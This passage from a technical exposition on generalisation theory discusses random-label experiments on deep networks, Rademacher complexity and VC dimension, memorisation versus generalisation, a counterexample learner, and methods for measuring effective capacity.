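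The larger data set was ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, where guessing would give 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues did not tune this run either, and thought some tuning would probably bring the accuracy to 100%. Regularisers lowered the accuracy only modestly, to 87.81% with weight decay and 91.18% with weight decay and dropout.

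With the default weight decay, Inception and the larger MLP reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the smaller MLP reached 99.21%, but AlexNet failed to converge. Inception also reached 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with random flips and rotations, though both runs needed more epochs and a changed decay setting. These last two accuracies are running averages over altered images, so they do not convert directly into a random-label correlation.

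Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing each label, with probability $p$, with a random class. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every value of $p$, while test error rose steadily with $p$ towards 90%, the error rate of guessing. At intermediate values, the networks memorised the wrong labels and still learned something useful from the correct ones.

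In other runs, Zhang and colleagues applied one random permutation of the pixels to every image, then a different permutation to each image, and finally replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise. The networks could still fit the training set. Because empirical Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs, the Gaussian runs provide evidence about complexity on noise rather than on photographs. The networks began to fit the noise images sooner than they did photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are farther apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which would make it easier to assign them arbitrary labels.

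The main result has been reproduced on other data. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks reached zero training error on random labels across several data sets but did not generalise to either random or true test labels.

### From many classes to two

These experiments used 10 or 1,000 classes, while Rademacher complexity is defined for two. Zhang and colleagues called the two-class version "straightforward" but did not work out the conversion, which takes a few lines.

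Before drawing any labels, we split the $K$ classes into two equal halves and call one half plus and the other minus. A class drawn uniformly at random is equally likely to be plus or minus, so the random classes become fair coin tosses. We convert the network's predictions to signs in the same way. Whenever the network predicts the correct class, it also gets the sign right, and some of its wrong predictions will have the right sign by luck. If its accuracy on the random classes is $A$, its accuracy on the signs is therefore at least $A$, and its random-label correlation is at least $2A-1$.

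For ImageNet this is $2\times0.952-1=0.904$. On CIFAR-10 it is 1 for Inception, 0.996 for AlexNet and 0.987 for the smaller MLP.

Counting the lucky errors gives a better estimate. A wrong class falls in the same half as the correct one in a fraction $(K/2-1)/(K-1)$ of all equal splits. Averaged over splits, the correlation is therefore exactly

$$\frac{KA-1}{K-1}.$$

This value is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect fit and $2A-1$ when $K=2$. It is 0.95 for ImageNet. The complexity itself is the same for every split, because reordering the network's output units turns one split into another.

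With 1.28 million labels, the margin for a single draw is about 0.002, so this run shows with 95% confidence that the two-class complexity is at least 0.90.

Now put this value into the bound, for the task of deciding which half an image's class belongs to. The confidence term is $3\sqrt{3.69/2{,}562{,}334}\approx0.004$. Even with zero training error, the guarantee is no better than

$$0+0.90+0.004\approx0.90,$$

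or "true error is at most 90%", which is vacuous. The actual error on this task is much lower. Trained on the true labels without regularisers, Inception V3 had a test accuracy of 59.80% on the 1,000 classes, which corresponds to an error of about 20% on the two halves, averaged over splits.

Regularisation does not make the bound useful. The lowest training accuracy on ImageNet with random labels, 87.81% with weight decay, gives a correlation of at least 0.756. At zero training error, a useful bound requires a correlation below about 0.496.

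The conversion is useful only for high accuracies. If a network fits 40% of images labelled at random with 1,000 classes, $2A-1$ is negative and therefore uninformative, while the average over splits is 0.40. A network trained directly on two random labels might score much higher, since it has less to memorise per image.

### A network that fits every labelling

For some networks, no training is needed to find the complexity. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any outputs whatever on $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates each. The network computes

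$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0).$$

Each term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The proof constructs the weights in three steps:

1. Choose a direction $a$ in which no two inputs have the same projection $a\cdot x$. Almost any direction will do. Number the inputs in order of their projections $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_n$.
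2. Place one threshold just before each projection, so that $b_1<t_1<b_2<t_2<\dots<b_n<t_n$. Unit $j$ is then off for every input before the $j$-th and on from the $j$-th onwards.
3. Choose the output weights in order. The first weight $w_1$ sets the output on the first input. The second sets the output on the second input without disturbing the first, because unit 2 is still off there, and so on to the end.

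In matrix terms, the third step solves a triangular system of equations with no zeros on the diagonal, which always has a solution.

For example, three inputs with projections 1, 2 and 3 might have the labels $+,-,+$, which no single threshold on the projection can match. With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the first input requires $0.5w_1=1$, so $w_1=2$. The second requires $1.5\times2+0.5w_2=-1$, so $w_2=-8$. The third requires $2.5\times2-1.5\times8+0.5w_3=1$, so $w_3=16$.

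The construction uses $n$ output weights, $n$ thresholds and the $d$ coordinates of $a$. Since the class matches every pattern of signs, its empirical Rademacher complexity is exactly 1.

The theorem does not cover every network with at least $2n+d$ weights, because its construction is also very wide. For the CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colours, $d$ is 2,352 and the total is 102,352 weights, about a twelfth of the number in the smallest network they trained. But the construction has 50,000 hidden units, which all share the direction $a$. An ordinary fully connected network of that width gives each unit its own direction and has about 118 million weights. It contains the construction as a special case, so its complexity is also 1. The theorem does not cover an MLP with 512 hidden units, however many weights it has. Zhang and colleagues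 also give a deeper version, with $k$ layers and a width of order $n/k$.

The theorem describes what a network can represent, but gradient descent might never find the weights that represent it. The experiments are evidence about effective capacity, which is what a training procedure can fit in practice.

### How fitting true labels differs from fitting random ones

Empirical Rademacher complexity is the same whether a network trains on true or random labels, so it cannot explain why only the network trained on true labels generalises. Several other quantities differ between the two networks.

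**Training time** is the most obvious. Zhang and colleagues found that random labels slowed convergence on CIFAR-10 by a factor of less than about four. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) showed that the factor depends on the amount of data. When some of the training images were replaced with Gaussian noise, the time needed to reach 100% training accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose much faster when more of the images were noise. An extra real image often repeats a pattern that the network has already learned, but an extra noise image must be memorised.

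The order of learning also differs between real and random data. Arpit and colleagues trained an MLP for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise images, the differences between examples were no larger than expected by chance. Random labels on real images gave an intermediate result, which suggests that the network still used some patterns shared between images.

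Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels and found that the networks learned the simple patterns first. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they memorised the wrong labels.

Their measure of complexity gave a similar result. It is the fraction of validation images that lie so close to a decision boundary that an imperceptible change to the pixels would alter the prediction. This fraction grew during training and was much higher for networks trained on random labels or noise images than for those trained on real data. It is a property of the trained function, so it can differ between two networks from the same hypothesis class.

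Arpit and colleagues agreed with Zhang and colleagues that traditional learning theory does not explain why these networks generalise, but disagreed with them about regularisation. Arpit's group trained a convolutional network on true and random CIFAR-10 labels, trying each regulariser at many strengths. Dropout, especially when combined with adversarial training, could greatly reduce the fit to random labels with little loss of validation accuracy on the true ones. The group concluded that regularisers control how fast networks memorise, and that a useful notion of capacity has to depend on the data.

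Networks trained on random labels differ more from one another in what they learn than networks trained on true labels do. Gu and Tresp (2019) compared the two cases in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* and summarised the result as one way to learn and many ways to memorise.

**The rank of the weights** is a more recent addition. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, repeated the experiment with an MLP, a convolutional network called VGG and an LSTM, a network for sequences. Yunis tracked the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th singular value and $p_i=s_i/\sum_j s_j$ is its share of the total, the thesis defines effective rank as

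$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The effective rank of a weight matrix is low when a few directions dominate and high when many matter equally. To compare layers, Yunis et al. divided it by the matrix's ordinary rank.

The MLP reached zero training error on both true and random labels, but its inner layers had a much lower effective rank with true labels. Yunis suggests that the lower rank reflects structure shared by images of the same class. The main directions of neighbouring layers also aligned in both cases, but the alignment lasted only with true labels. The results for VGG and the LSTM were similar but weaker, and the LSTM did not fit the random labels perfectly. These are correlations in three networks, so they do not establish that low rank causes generalisation.

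### The 2021 restatement

In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, published five years after the first version of the paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) presented the experiment as a check on any proposed explanation of generalisation. A researcher computes the proposed measure for a network trained on true labels and for one trained on random labels. If the two values are the same, the measure cannot explain why only the first network generalises.

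Rademacher complexity and VC dimension fail this check because they describe the whole hypothesis class. Uniform stability, which bounds how much replacing one training example can change the predictions, fails because it does not depend on how the labels are distributed. Effective rank passes, at least in Yunis's networks. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since the number of epochs to convergence would also pass.

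The usual regularisers do not explain the difference either. Switching off data augmentation, dropout and weight decay lowered Inception V3's test accuracy on ImageNet from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

The puzzle also arises with kernel methods, which are linear models on a very large set of features. Zhang and colleagues used one that can fit any labels exactly. Without regularisation, its test error was 1.2% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its test error was 46% on raw pixels and 17% when a convolutional network with random filters processed the images first.

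The 2021 version also surveys the work that followed, including tighter bounds, studies of which solutions gradient descent tends to find, and research on models that fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. It concludes that a full mathematical account is still missing.

### How researchers read the result in 2026

The random-label experiment shows that the functions gradient descent can reach do not form a simple class, as *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains. If they did, training error would be close to true error for every function in the class. Random labels force the true error to be high, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero. This rules out one possible defence of the classical theory, that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can represent.

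This argument counts every function that training can reach on any labels. Training on natural labels could still reach a much smaller set of functions, and the findings on learning order and rank are consistent with that possibility. A theory based on that smaller set would have to take the data into account.

Sterkenburg and colleagues do not think the classical theory has been refuted. Its theorems are still true, but deep networks do not meet their conditions. A guarantee that holds for every possible data distribution requires a simple function class, while a network only has to perform well on the distribution its data come from.

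A 2026 Alignment Forum post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, gives a harsher verdict. It describes a research programme in early 2016 whose researchers hoped to find some sense in which trained networks are simple and to derive useful error bounds from it. The random-label experiments ruled out doing this with any measure based only on the hypothesis class and on data-independent properties of the training algorithm. Its author admits that "killed" is an exaggeration and that the paper left many theoretical approaches untouched. The word is certainly too strong as history, since the 2021 survey lists a series of new bounds published after 2016.

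A commenter on the post objected that VC dimension is largely defunct in modern theory, and pointed to work on very wide networks that uses other notions of generalisation. The author replied that theory deserves more investment, but that the classical approach was unlikely to work. After further reading, the author became slightly more positive about mean-field theory, one branch of the work on wide networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment. It presents five lines of evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning, which it calls "learning mechanics", is emerging, and answers common arguments that a fundamental theory is impossible.

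Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes the original paper's title: understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson accepts that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension do not explain the results. But older bounds, including the PAC-Bayes family, depend on which functions are favoured in advance, so they can give a useful guarantee for a simple function even when its class also contains functions that fit noise.

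Wilson's examples support the claim that this behaviour is not unique to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150, with a stronger penalty on its higher powers, can fit pure noise perfectly and still fit a sensible curve when the data have one. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, reproduces the CIFAR-10 pattern of fitting noisy labels while still generalising reasonably well. Its marginal likelihood, the probability it assigns to the training labels before it is fitted to them, falls as more labels are altered. This quantity corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes bound and passes the 2021 check.

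Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind are incomplete, because whether an individual function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and no language is privileged. Wilson's bounds avoid part of the problem because they hold for any preference fixed before seeing the data. But they would also hold for a preference that favoured useless functions, though they would then be loose. The bounds can certify that a particular network generalises, but they do not explain why training on natural images leads to functions that a reasonable preference favours.

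## Why failing to fit random labels does not prove low complexity

Rademacher complexity depends on the function in the class that best fits each set of random labels, but training produces only one function for each set, and it may not be the best one. A model can therefore fail to fit random labels even if its hypothesis class is complex, so this failure does not show that the generalisation bound guarantees good performance on new data.

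### A training run gives a lower bound

Let $h_\sigma$ be the network that training returns for the random labels $\sigma$. It belongs to the class $H$, so it cannot match the labels better than the best function in $H$ does:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h_\sigma(x_i)\;\le\;\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i).$$

Averaging both sides over $\sigma$ gives the random-label correlation on the left and the complexity on the right. They differ by the optimiser's average shortfall, which the experiment does not measure.

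A high score therefore proves high complexity. Ignoring sampling error from the limited number of draws, a score of 0.95 means the complexity is between 0.95 and 1, while a score of 0.05 only means it is between 0.05 and 1. The generalisation bound requires an upper limit on complexity, which a low score does not provide.

In the extreme case of a zero learning rate, the network keeps its initial weights, which do not depend on the random labels, so its correlation with the labels averages 0. This is true of every architecture, including the two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units whose complexity on CIFAR-10 is exactly 1.

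AlexNet is a more realistic case. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it reached 99.82% accuracy on random labels without weight decay but failed to converge with it. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training but does not change which functions the architecture can represent. Someone who had trained only with weight decay might have reported a low complexity for a class whose complexity is close to 1.

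Weight decay does not reduce the set of classifiers that a plain ReLU network can represent. Zhang and colleagues describe weight decay as equivalent to confining the weights to a ball, but any plain ReLU network can be shrunk into the ball without changing its predictions. Multiplying all the weights by some $c<1$ and the biases in layer $l$ by $c^l$ multiplies the scores of a network with $L$ layers by $c^L$, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. This argument does not settle the case of AlexNet, because AlexNet also has normalisation layers, for which the rescaling is not exact. Perhaps no AlexNet in the ball fits the random labels, or perhaps one does and training failed to find it. Zhang and colleagues did not retune the training for random labels, so their result does not distinguish between these explanations.

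### Separating optimisation failure from low capacity

A network can fail to learn a function it can represent. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that a proof that suitable weights exist does not guarantee that training will find them. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes networks that are large enough to fit a specially constructed function perfectly but may still learn only its low-frequency components, the parts that vary slowly with the input. The 2017 paper acknowledges that other researchers had found global minima easy to reach.

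Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, took unusual care to rule out incomplete training. They measured the largest number of examples that a network could fit perfectly, and required each run to meet three conditions:

- The gradient was below a fixed threshold.
- The training loss had stabilised.
- The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, had no negative eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue would mean that the loss could still fall in some direction.

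They also tuned the learning rate and batch size for each setting, left out weight decay, and repeated each failed run with three new seeds.

These checks detect runs that stop too early, but a run can pass them all at a poor local minimum, where no small step improves the fit even though another function in the class fits much better. In the same study, networks trained on true labels with stochastic gradient descent fitted more examples than identical networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, so the full-batch runs must have stopped at minima that were not the best available. Stochastic gradient descent did not show this advantage on random labels.

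If a network scores low on random labels, the following checks can show whether the optimiser is to blame:

- **Train for longer.** If accuracy is still rising, the score is not final.
- **Retune on the random labels.** Try other learning rates and batch sizes, with every regulariser switched off. If any setting raises the score, the original settings were part of the problem.
- **Use fewer examples.** A network with a million weights that cannot fit 500 random labels almost certainly has a training problem.
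- **Widen the network.** A wider network can reproduce a narrower one by setting the extra weights to zero, so its complexity is at least as high. If its score is clearly lower, optimisation has failed.
- **Plant a labelling.** Label the inputs with the predictions of another network of the same architecture, then train a new network on those labels from scratch. A perfect fit exists by construction, so any shortfall is due to the optimiser.

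The planted labels should be hard to learn, so a network with random weights is a poor source of them. Its function tends to be simple, and *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* describes such networks as far less complex than they could be. A network that has memorised random labels under different training settings is a better source. For AlexNet, one could take the predictions of the copy trained without weight decay and test whether training with weight decay can reproduce them.

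Passing all of these checks makes low capacity more plausible but does not prove it, because each check can only raise the lower bound. A proof needs an upper bound, which requires an argument that covers every function in the class, such as the counting argument used earlier for thresholds.

### Counting only what training can reach

Functions that training never finds might seem irrelevant. Bartlett and colleagues make a similar point about maximal discrepancy, where the same algorithm produces both the classifier and the penalty. They write that "the theorem is still applicable" if the algorithm misses the minimum over the full class because it minimises over a smaller one.

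The remark is correct because the theorem then applies to the smaller class $G$ instead of $H$. But using a random-label score this way requires two conditions.

For every labelling of the sample, training must return the function in $G$ that fits it best. Otherwise, the score is only a lower bound on the complexity of $G$. An approximate fit is enough if the size of the shortfall is known and can be added to the score.

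The class $G$ must be chosen before anyone sees the sample. The proof of the bound swaps training examples with ghost examples, and the supremum must be over the same functions before and after the swap. If $G$ depends on the sample, the swap can change $G$, and this step fails.

Both conditions hold, for example, when someone sets every layer except the last to random weights before seeing the data, then uses an exact search to find the last layer with the fewest errors. The score then estimates the complexity of linear classifiers on those random features, and the resulting guarantee is valid for that restricted learner. When gradient descent trains a whole network and the score is low, we usually have no reason to expect either condition to hold.

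### A learner that scores zero and fails on new data

The following example shows how badly the inference can fail. The inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true label $r(x)$ is plus when $x>\tfrac12$ and minus otherwise. A learner receives 50,000 labelled points and proceeds as follows:

1. Count how many of the labels agree with $r$.
2. If fewer than 75% agree, treat the labels as random and return the constant function "always plus".
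3. Otherwise, return a table that gives each training point its training label and every other input the wrong label, $-r(x)$.

The learner does not need $r$ in advance. It could use the threshold that best fits the labels, since thresholds fit random labels barely better than chance.

When the labels are coin tosses, the probability that at least 75% of them agree with $r$ is at most $e^{-n/8}=e^{-6250}$ by Hoeffding's inequality. The learner therefore returns the constant function, and its random-label correlation averages 0. When the labels are true, they all agree with $r$, so the learner returns the table. Its training error is 0, but its true error is 100%, because a new input almost certainly isn't in the table.

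If the score equaled the complexity, the bound would guarantee a true error of at most $0+0+0.018$, or 1.8%. The class used in the theorem determines which condition fails.

| Class | Fixed in advance? | Complexity | Learner's average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the learner could return on any sample | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Everything it could return on these inputs, with any labels | no | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
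| The constant function and the table for the true labels | no | about 0.003 | about 0.003 |

The class of everything the learner could return on any sample can match every labelling of the 50,000 points. For any labelling $\sigma$, we can build a full training set from the points where $\sigma$ agrees with $r$ and enough new points, all labelled correctly. The learner then returns a table that equals $r$ on the chosen points and $-r$ on the rest of the 50,000, which is $\sigma$. The complexity is therefore 1, and the bound is valid but vacuous. The learner returns a constant even though the class contains a perfect match, so exact minimisation fails.

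Suppose instead that the class contains only what the learner could return on these particular inputs. Its tables agree with $r$ on at least 75% of the points, while a random labelling agrees with $r$ on about half. The closest table therefore differs from the random labels on a quarter of the points, so its correlation with them is 0.5. Even if we use this complexity instead of the score, the theorem would give a maximum error of about 52%, and that bound is false. The theorem does not apply because the class depends on the sample.

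The class contains only two functions, so exact minimisation holds to within 0.003. But the class still depends on the sample, and applying the theorem to it would wrongly guarantee an error of about 2%.

Adding a little label noise would expose this learner. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, compare ordinary training with training after a small fraction of the labels has been replaced by random ones. They show that the gap between training and test accuracy is at most the sum of three quantities, each measured against the original labels and counted as zero if negative:

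- The **robustness gap** is the fall in training accuracy caused by the noise.
- The **memorisation gap** is the training accuracy on all points minus the accuracy on the mislabelled ones.
- The **rationality gap** is the accuracy on mislabelled training points minus the accuracy on new points after training without noise.

Replacing 5% of the labels in the example makes about 2.5% of them wrong. The learner copies the wrong labels into its table, so its robustness gap is 2.5 points and its memorisation gap is 97.5 points. The rationality gap is 0 because the learner gets both the mislabelled points and new points wrong.

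If the learner's table instead gives each training point the label $r(x)$, rather than the label supplied, the learner corrects every mislabelled point, and its robustness and memorisation gaps are both 0. But it still gets every new input wrong, so its rationality gap is 100 points. Resistance to label noise therefore does not guarantee generalisation either.

Bansal and colleagues found that the rationality gap was typically small in practice. They also proved that a procedure with a large rationality gap can be turned into one with better test performance. In this example, adding each new input to the training set with a random label and retraining is enough, because the learner then corrects that label. But the rationality gap cannot be computed from the training set alone, because it includes test accuracy.

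### The claim about self-adaptive training

*Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* draws a cautious version of this inference about a real training method. Self-adaptive training begins with some ordinary epochs, then starts to revise the labels. For each image $i$ it stores a soft label $t_i$, which is a list of class probabilities, and moves it towards the model's current prediction $p_i$:

$$t_i\leftarrow\alpha\,t_i+(1-\alpha)\,p_i.$$

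It also weights each image by the largest probability in $t_i$, so uncertain images count for less.

The experiment used a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. It also included mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels. The correlations below use the ten-class conversion given earlier.

| Training method | Training accuracy on random labels | Random-label correlation |
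|---|---|---|
| Methods that fit the training set | 100% | 1 |
| Mixup | 12.1% | 0.023 |
| Self-adaptive, with or without mixup | 10.2% | 0.002 |

In each of several self-adaptive runs, the soft labels converged to almost exactly 10% for every class, and the model predicted the most common class in the training data for every test image. Always predicting that class should match about 10.2% of 50,000 random labels, because the most common class makes up slightly more than its expected 10%. There was therefore no sign of memorisation in the trained models.

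The paper calls it "plausible" that the true Rademacher complexity of self-adaptive training is low, and says it has no full proof of generalisation. The measurement is informative about the method but weak evidence for low complexity, because self-adaptive training deliberately departs from exact minimisation. It stops fitting the original labels once it starts revising them. Runs on random labels also do not show which functions the method returns on natural labels. The learner in the counterexample likewise returned a constant function on random labels and a much more complicated function on structured ones.

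Unlike that learner, self-adaptive training generalises well. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94% with 20% label noise and 79% with 80% noise. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, its generalisation gap with 60% noise was 12 points, or 6 with mixup added. Models that fitted the training set had a gap of more than 59 points. These results come from held-out images, so they do not depend on any claim about complexity.

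*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), which introduced the method, split a CIFAR-10 training set with 40% label noise into images with untouched labels and images with randomised ones. It reports that the method consistently fits the correct labels. This suggests a small memorisation gap, but a guarantee would also need limits on the robustness and rationality gaps.

A proof based on Rademacher complexity would need an upper bound that covers all the functions self-adaptive training can return on any sample, including samples with natural labels. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* begins to address this by studying rare classes. It compares ordinary and self-adaptive training on data sets with 4,500 airplanes and between about 45 and 500 automobiles. The two methods performed similarly until label revision began at epoch 60. The self-adaptive models then became worse at recognising automobiles,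 drastically so in the two most unbalanced data sets.

The paper argues that a method that overrules rare labels can produce only a limited set of labellings, but this does not imply low Rademacher complexity. For example, a function class could contain every binary labelling of 50,000 points in which each label appears on at least 40% of them. None of these labellings has a rare label, but labelling the points by coin toss almost always produces one of them, so the Rademacher complexity of the class is almost exactly 1.

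### Complexity measures that take the learner into account

Some theorems allow the class to depend on the data. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) considers learners that use the sample $S$ to choose a hypothesis set $H_S$, then pick a function from that set. The classical theorem still applies to the union of these sets over all possible samples, but this union can be very rich, and in the counterexample it has complexity 1.

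Foster and colleagues instead require the set to be stable. If two samples differ in one example, every function in one hypothesis set must have a counterpart in the other whose loss differs by at most $\beta$ on every possible example. One form of their guarantee adds to the training error twice a modified Rademacher complexity, computed on errors, and the term

$$(1+2\beta n)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

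With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this term is 0.016 if $\beta=1/n$ but 5.5 if $\beta=0.01$, so the guarantee is useful only if the set is extremely stable. In the counterexample, $\beta$ is 1 because removing a point from the training set changes the predicted label for that point from right to wrong.

Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, build the class from the learner's outputs. They take two independent samples with their true labels and form mixed samples by choosing the $i$-th example from either one. Running the learner on each of the $2^n$ possible mixtures gives a finite class. The algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of this class, computed from its members' errors on one of the two samples. The expected generalisation gap is at most twice the average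 of this complexity.

This class depends on the data, but swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples leaves the collection of mixtures, and therefore the class, unchanged, so that step of the proof still works.

This measure detects the failure in the counterexample. Every mixture has true labels, so the learner always returns a table that is right on the points in the mixture and wrong everywhere else. On either sample, these tables produce every possible pattern of errors. The complexity is therefore $\tfrac12$, the highest possible value when the signs multiply errors. The theorem then allows a gap of 100 points, which is the actual gap.

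Measuring this complexity exactly would take a second real sample and $2^n$ training runs. A few runs would again give only a lower bound. With a single run, one can compare the learner's errors on training points and unseen points, which amounts to an ordinary held-out test.

The practical alternative is to derive an upper bound mathematically. Sachs and colleagues do this for several types of learner, including stochastic gradient descent on smooth, strongly convex losses. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex, so the gradient descent result does not cover it. A small upper bound for self-adaptive training would be the kind of proof hoped for in *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion*.

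*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) combines a stability condition for random hypothesis sets with a Rademacher complexity term. Its bounds reduce to the classical ones when the hypothesis set is fixed.

### Nominal and effective capacity

Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish an architecture's nominal capacity, which covers every function it can express, from its effective capacity, which covers only the functions that training can reach. The two can differ because an optimisation algorithm may converge to only some of the expressible functions.

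The low training error of deep networks on random labels shows that their effective class is not simple, but a high training error would not show that a learner's effective class is simple, because a learner with a rich class can also fail to fit random labels. In the counterexample, the functions that the learner can reach across all samples have complexity 1, yet it never fits random labels. "Effective capacity" can therefore mean either how well a training procedure fits random labels or the richness of the class of functions it can reach, and only the richness of that class can limit the generalisation gap.

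## How to compare models that all fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 without regularisers. All five reached at least 99.34% accuracy on random labels, while their test accuracy on true labels ranged from 51% to 86%. The 50,000 random labels were too few to reach the limit of any of these networks, so we can't use random-label accuracy to rank them by capacity.

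To compare models that all fit random labels perfectly, one can repeat the test at several sample sizes and find where each model stops fitting them perfectly. For example, a linear classifier with 100 weights and one with 1,000 weights can both fit 150 random labels perfectly. With 1,000 labels, the larger classifier still can, but the smaller one's best correlation with the labels is at most about 0.68.

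A sweep might double the sample size at each step and repeat the training checks described earlier. If the whole data set is still too small to tell the models apart, drawing the labels from more classes gives the network more to memorise per input.

### Measuring a VC dimension

Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, reduced such a sweep to one number. They measured how far a classifier's error rates on two halves of a sample could be pushed apart, did this at several sample sizes, and fitted a theoretical curve whose only unknown is the VC dimension $h$. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, set out the procedure:

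1. Run the maximal discrepancy test described earlier on $2n$ newly generated examples, with $n$ in each half, and record the difference between the two error rates.
2. Repeat $m$ times with new data and average the differences.
3. Do the same at $k$ different values of $n$, then choose the $h$ whose curve lies closest to the averages.

If the generated labels are coin tosses, the recorded difference is simply the random-label correlation on $2n$ points. The curve depends only on the ratio $\tau=n/h$. It equals 1 when $\tau<\tfrac12$, and otherwise

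$$\Phi(\tau)=0.16\,\frac{\ln(2\tau)+1}{\tau-0.149}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{1.2\,(\tau-0.149)}{\ln(2\tau)+1}}+1\right).$$

The curve's shape comes from VC theory, but Vapnik and colleagues chose the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically. The constant 0.149 makes the curve's two pieces meet. An average difference of 0.49 at $n=200$ corresponds to $\tau=2$, so $h=n/\tau=100$.

The method recovered the known VC dimension of linear classifiers, which is their number of weights. The next table suggests why by comparing the curve with the values for linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs from the section on running the estimate.

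| Examples per weight ($2n/h$) | Fitted curve | Best linear classifier | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.49 | at most about 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.29 | at most about 0.68 | 0.26 |

The curve is close to the least-squares values and well below the supremum, so it describes what one kind of training achieves. A better optimiser would fit every label at two examples per weight, and the curve would then imply a VC dimension at least twice the true one. Using the curve for deep networks would require recalibrating its constants on networks of known VC dimension, but McDonald and colleagues point out that the VC dimension of multilayer networks is unknown.

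Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik raised a related doubt in *On the Effective VC Dimension* (1994). A measured VC dimension is meaningful only if error depends on sample size through a formula of the same form as the VC bound. They thought this assumption needed serious discussion because the bound greatly overestimates the error.

The estimates were also noisy. *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design* (Shao, Cherkassky and Li, 2000) kept the curve but replaced the original uniform spread of measurements with unequal sample sizes and numbers of repeats. In simulations, this gave more accurate estimates of the VC dimension, and models chosen with those estimates predicted better.

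McDonald and colleagues proved a bound on the error of the estimate, assuming that the average measurement follows the curve exactly, but the bound is too loose to use. Their constants imply that it would take more than 20 million training runs to be 95% confident that the estimate is within $0.1M$ of the true value, where $M$ is the largest VC dimension under consideration.

Mpoudeu (2017), in the doctoral dissertation *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection*, says that a borrowed result does not correctly fill a gap in the proof. Yet Mpoudeu and Clarke (2018), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, credit McDonald and colleagues with establishing that the estimate converges to the true value. Mpoudeu and Clarke blame the method's limited use on its instability, and their own version for regression adds a second layer of resampling to reduce that instability.

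### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, use a definition that needs no curve. The effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure $T$ is the largest sample size at which its average training error is close to zero:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T)=\max\big\{n:\ \mathbb E_{S\sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))]\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

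Here $D$ is the distribution of labelled examples, $S$ is a sample of $n$ of them, and $T(S)$ is the classifier that training returns. Nakkiran and colleagues set $\varepsilon=0.1$ and say they have no principled way to choose it. The choice can change the EMC a lot. For the best linear classifier on random two-class labels, the EMC is about two examples per weight when $\varepsilon$ is nearly 0, but the equation used earlier for linear classifiers allows up to 5.7 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

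The EMC depends on the labels because $D$ includes them. Consider a procedure that always returns the one-directional threshold with the lowest training error. If the true labels follow such a threshold, the procedure fits samples of any size, so its EMC is infinite. If the labels are coin tosses, its average training error is 0 on one point but $1/8$ on two, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ its EMC is 1.

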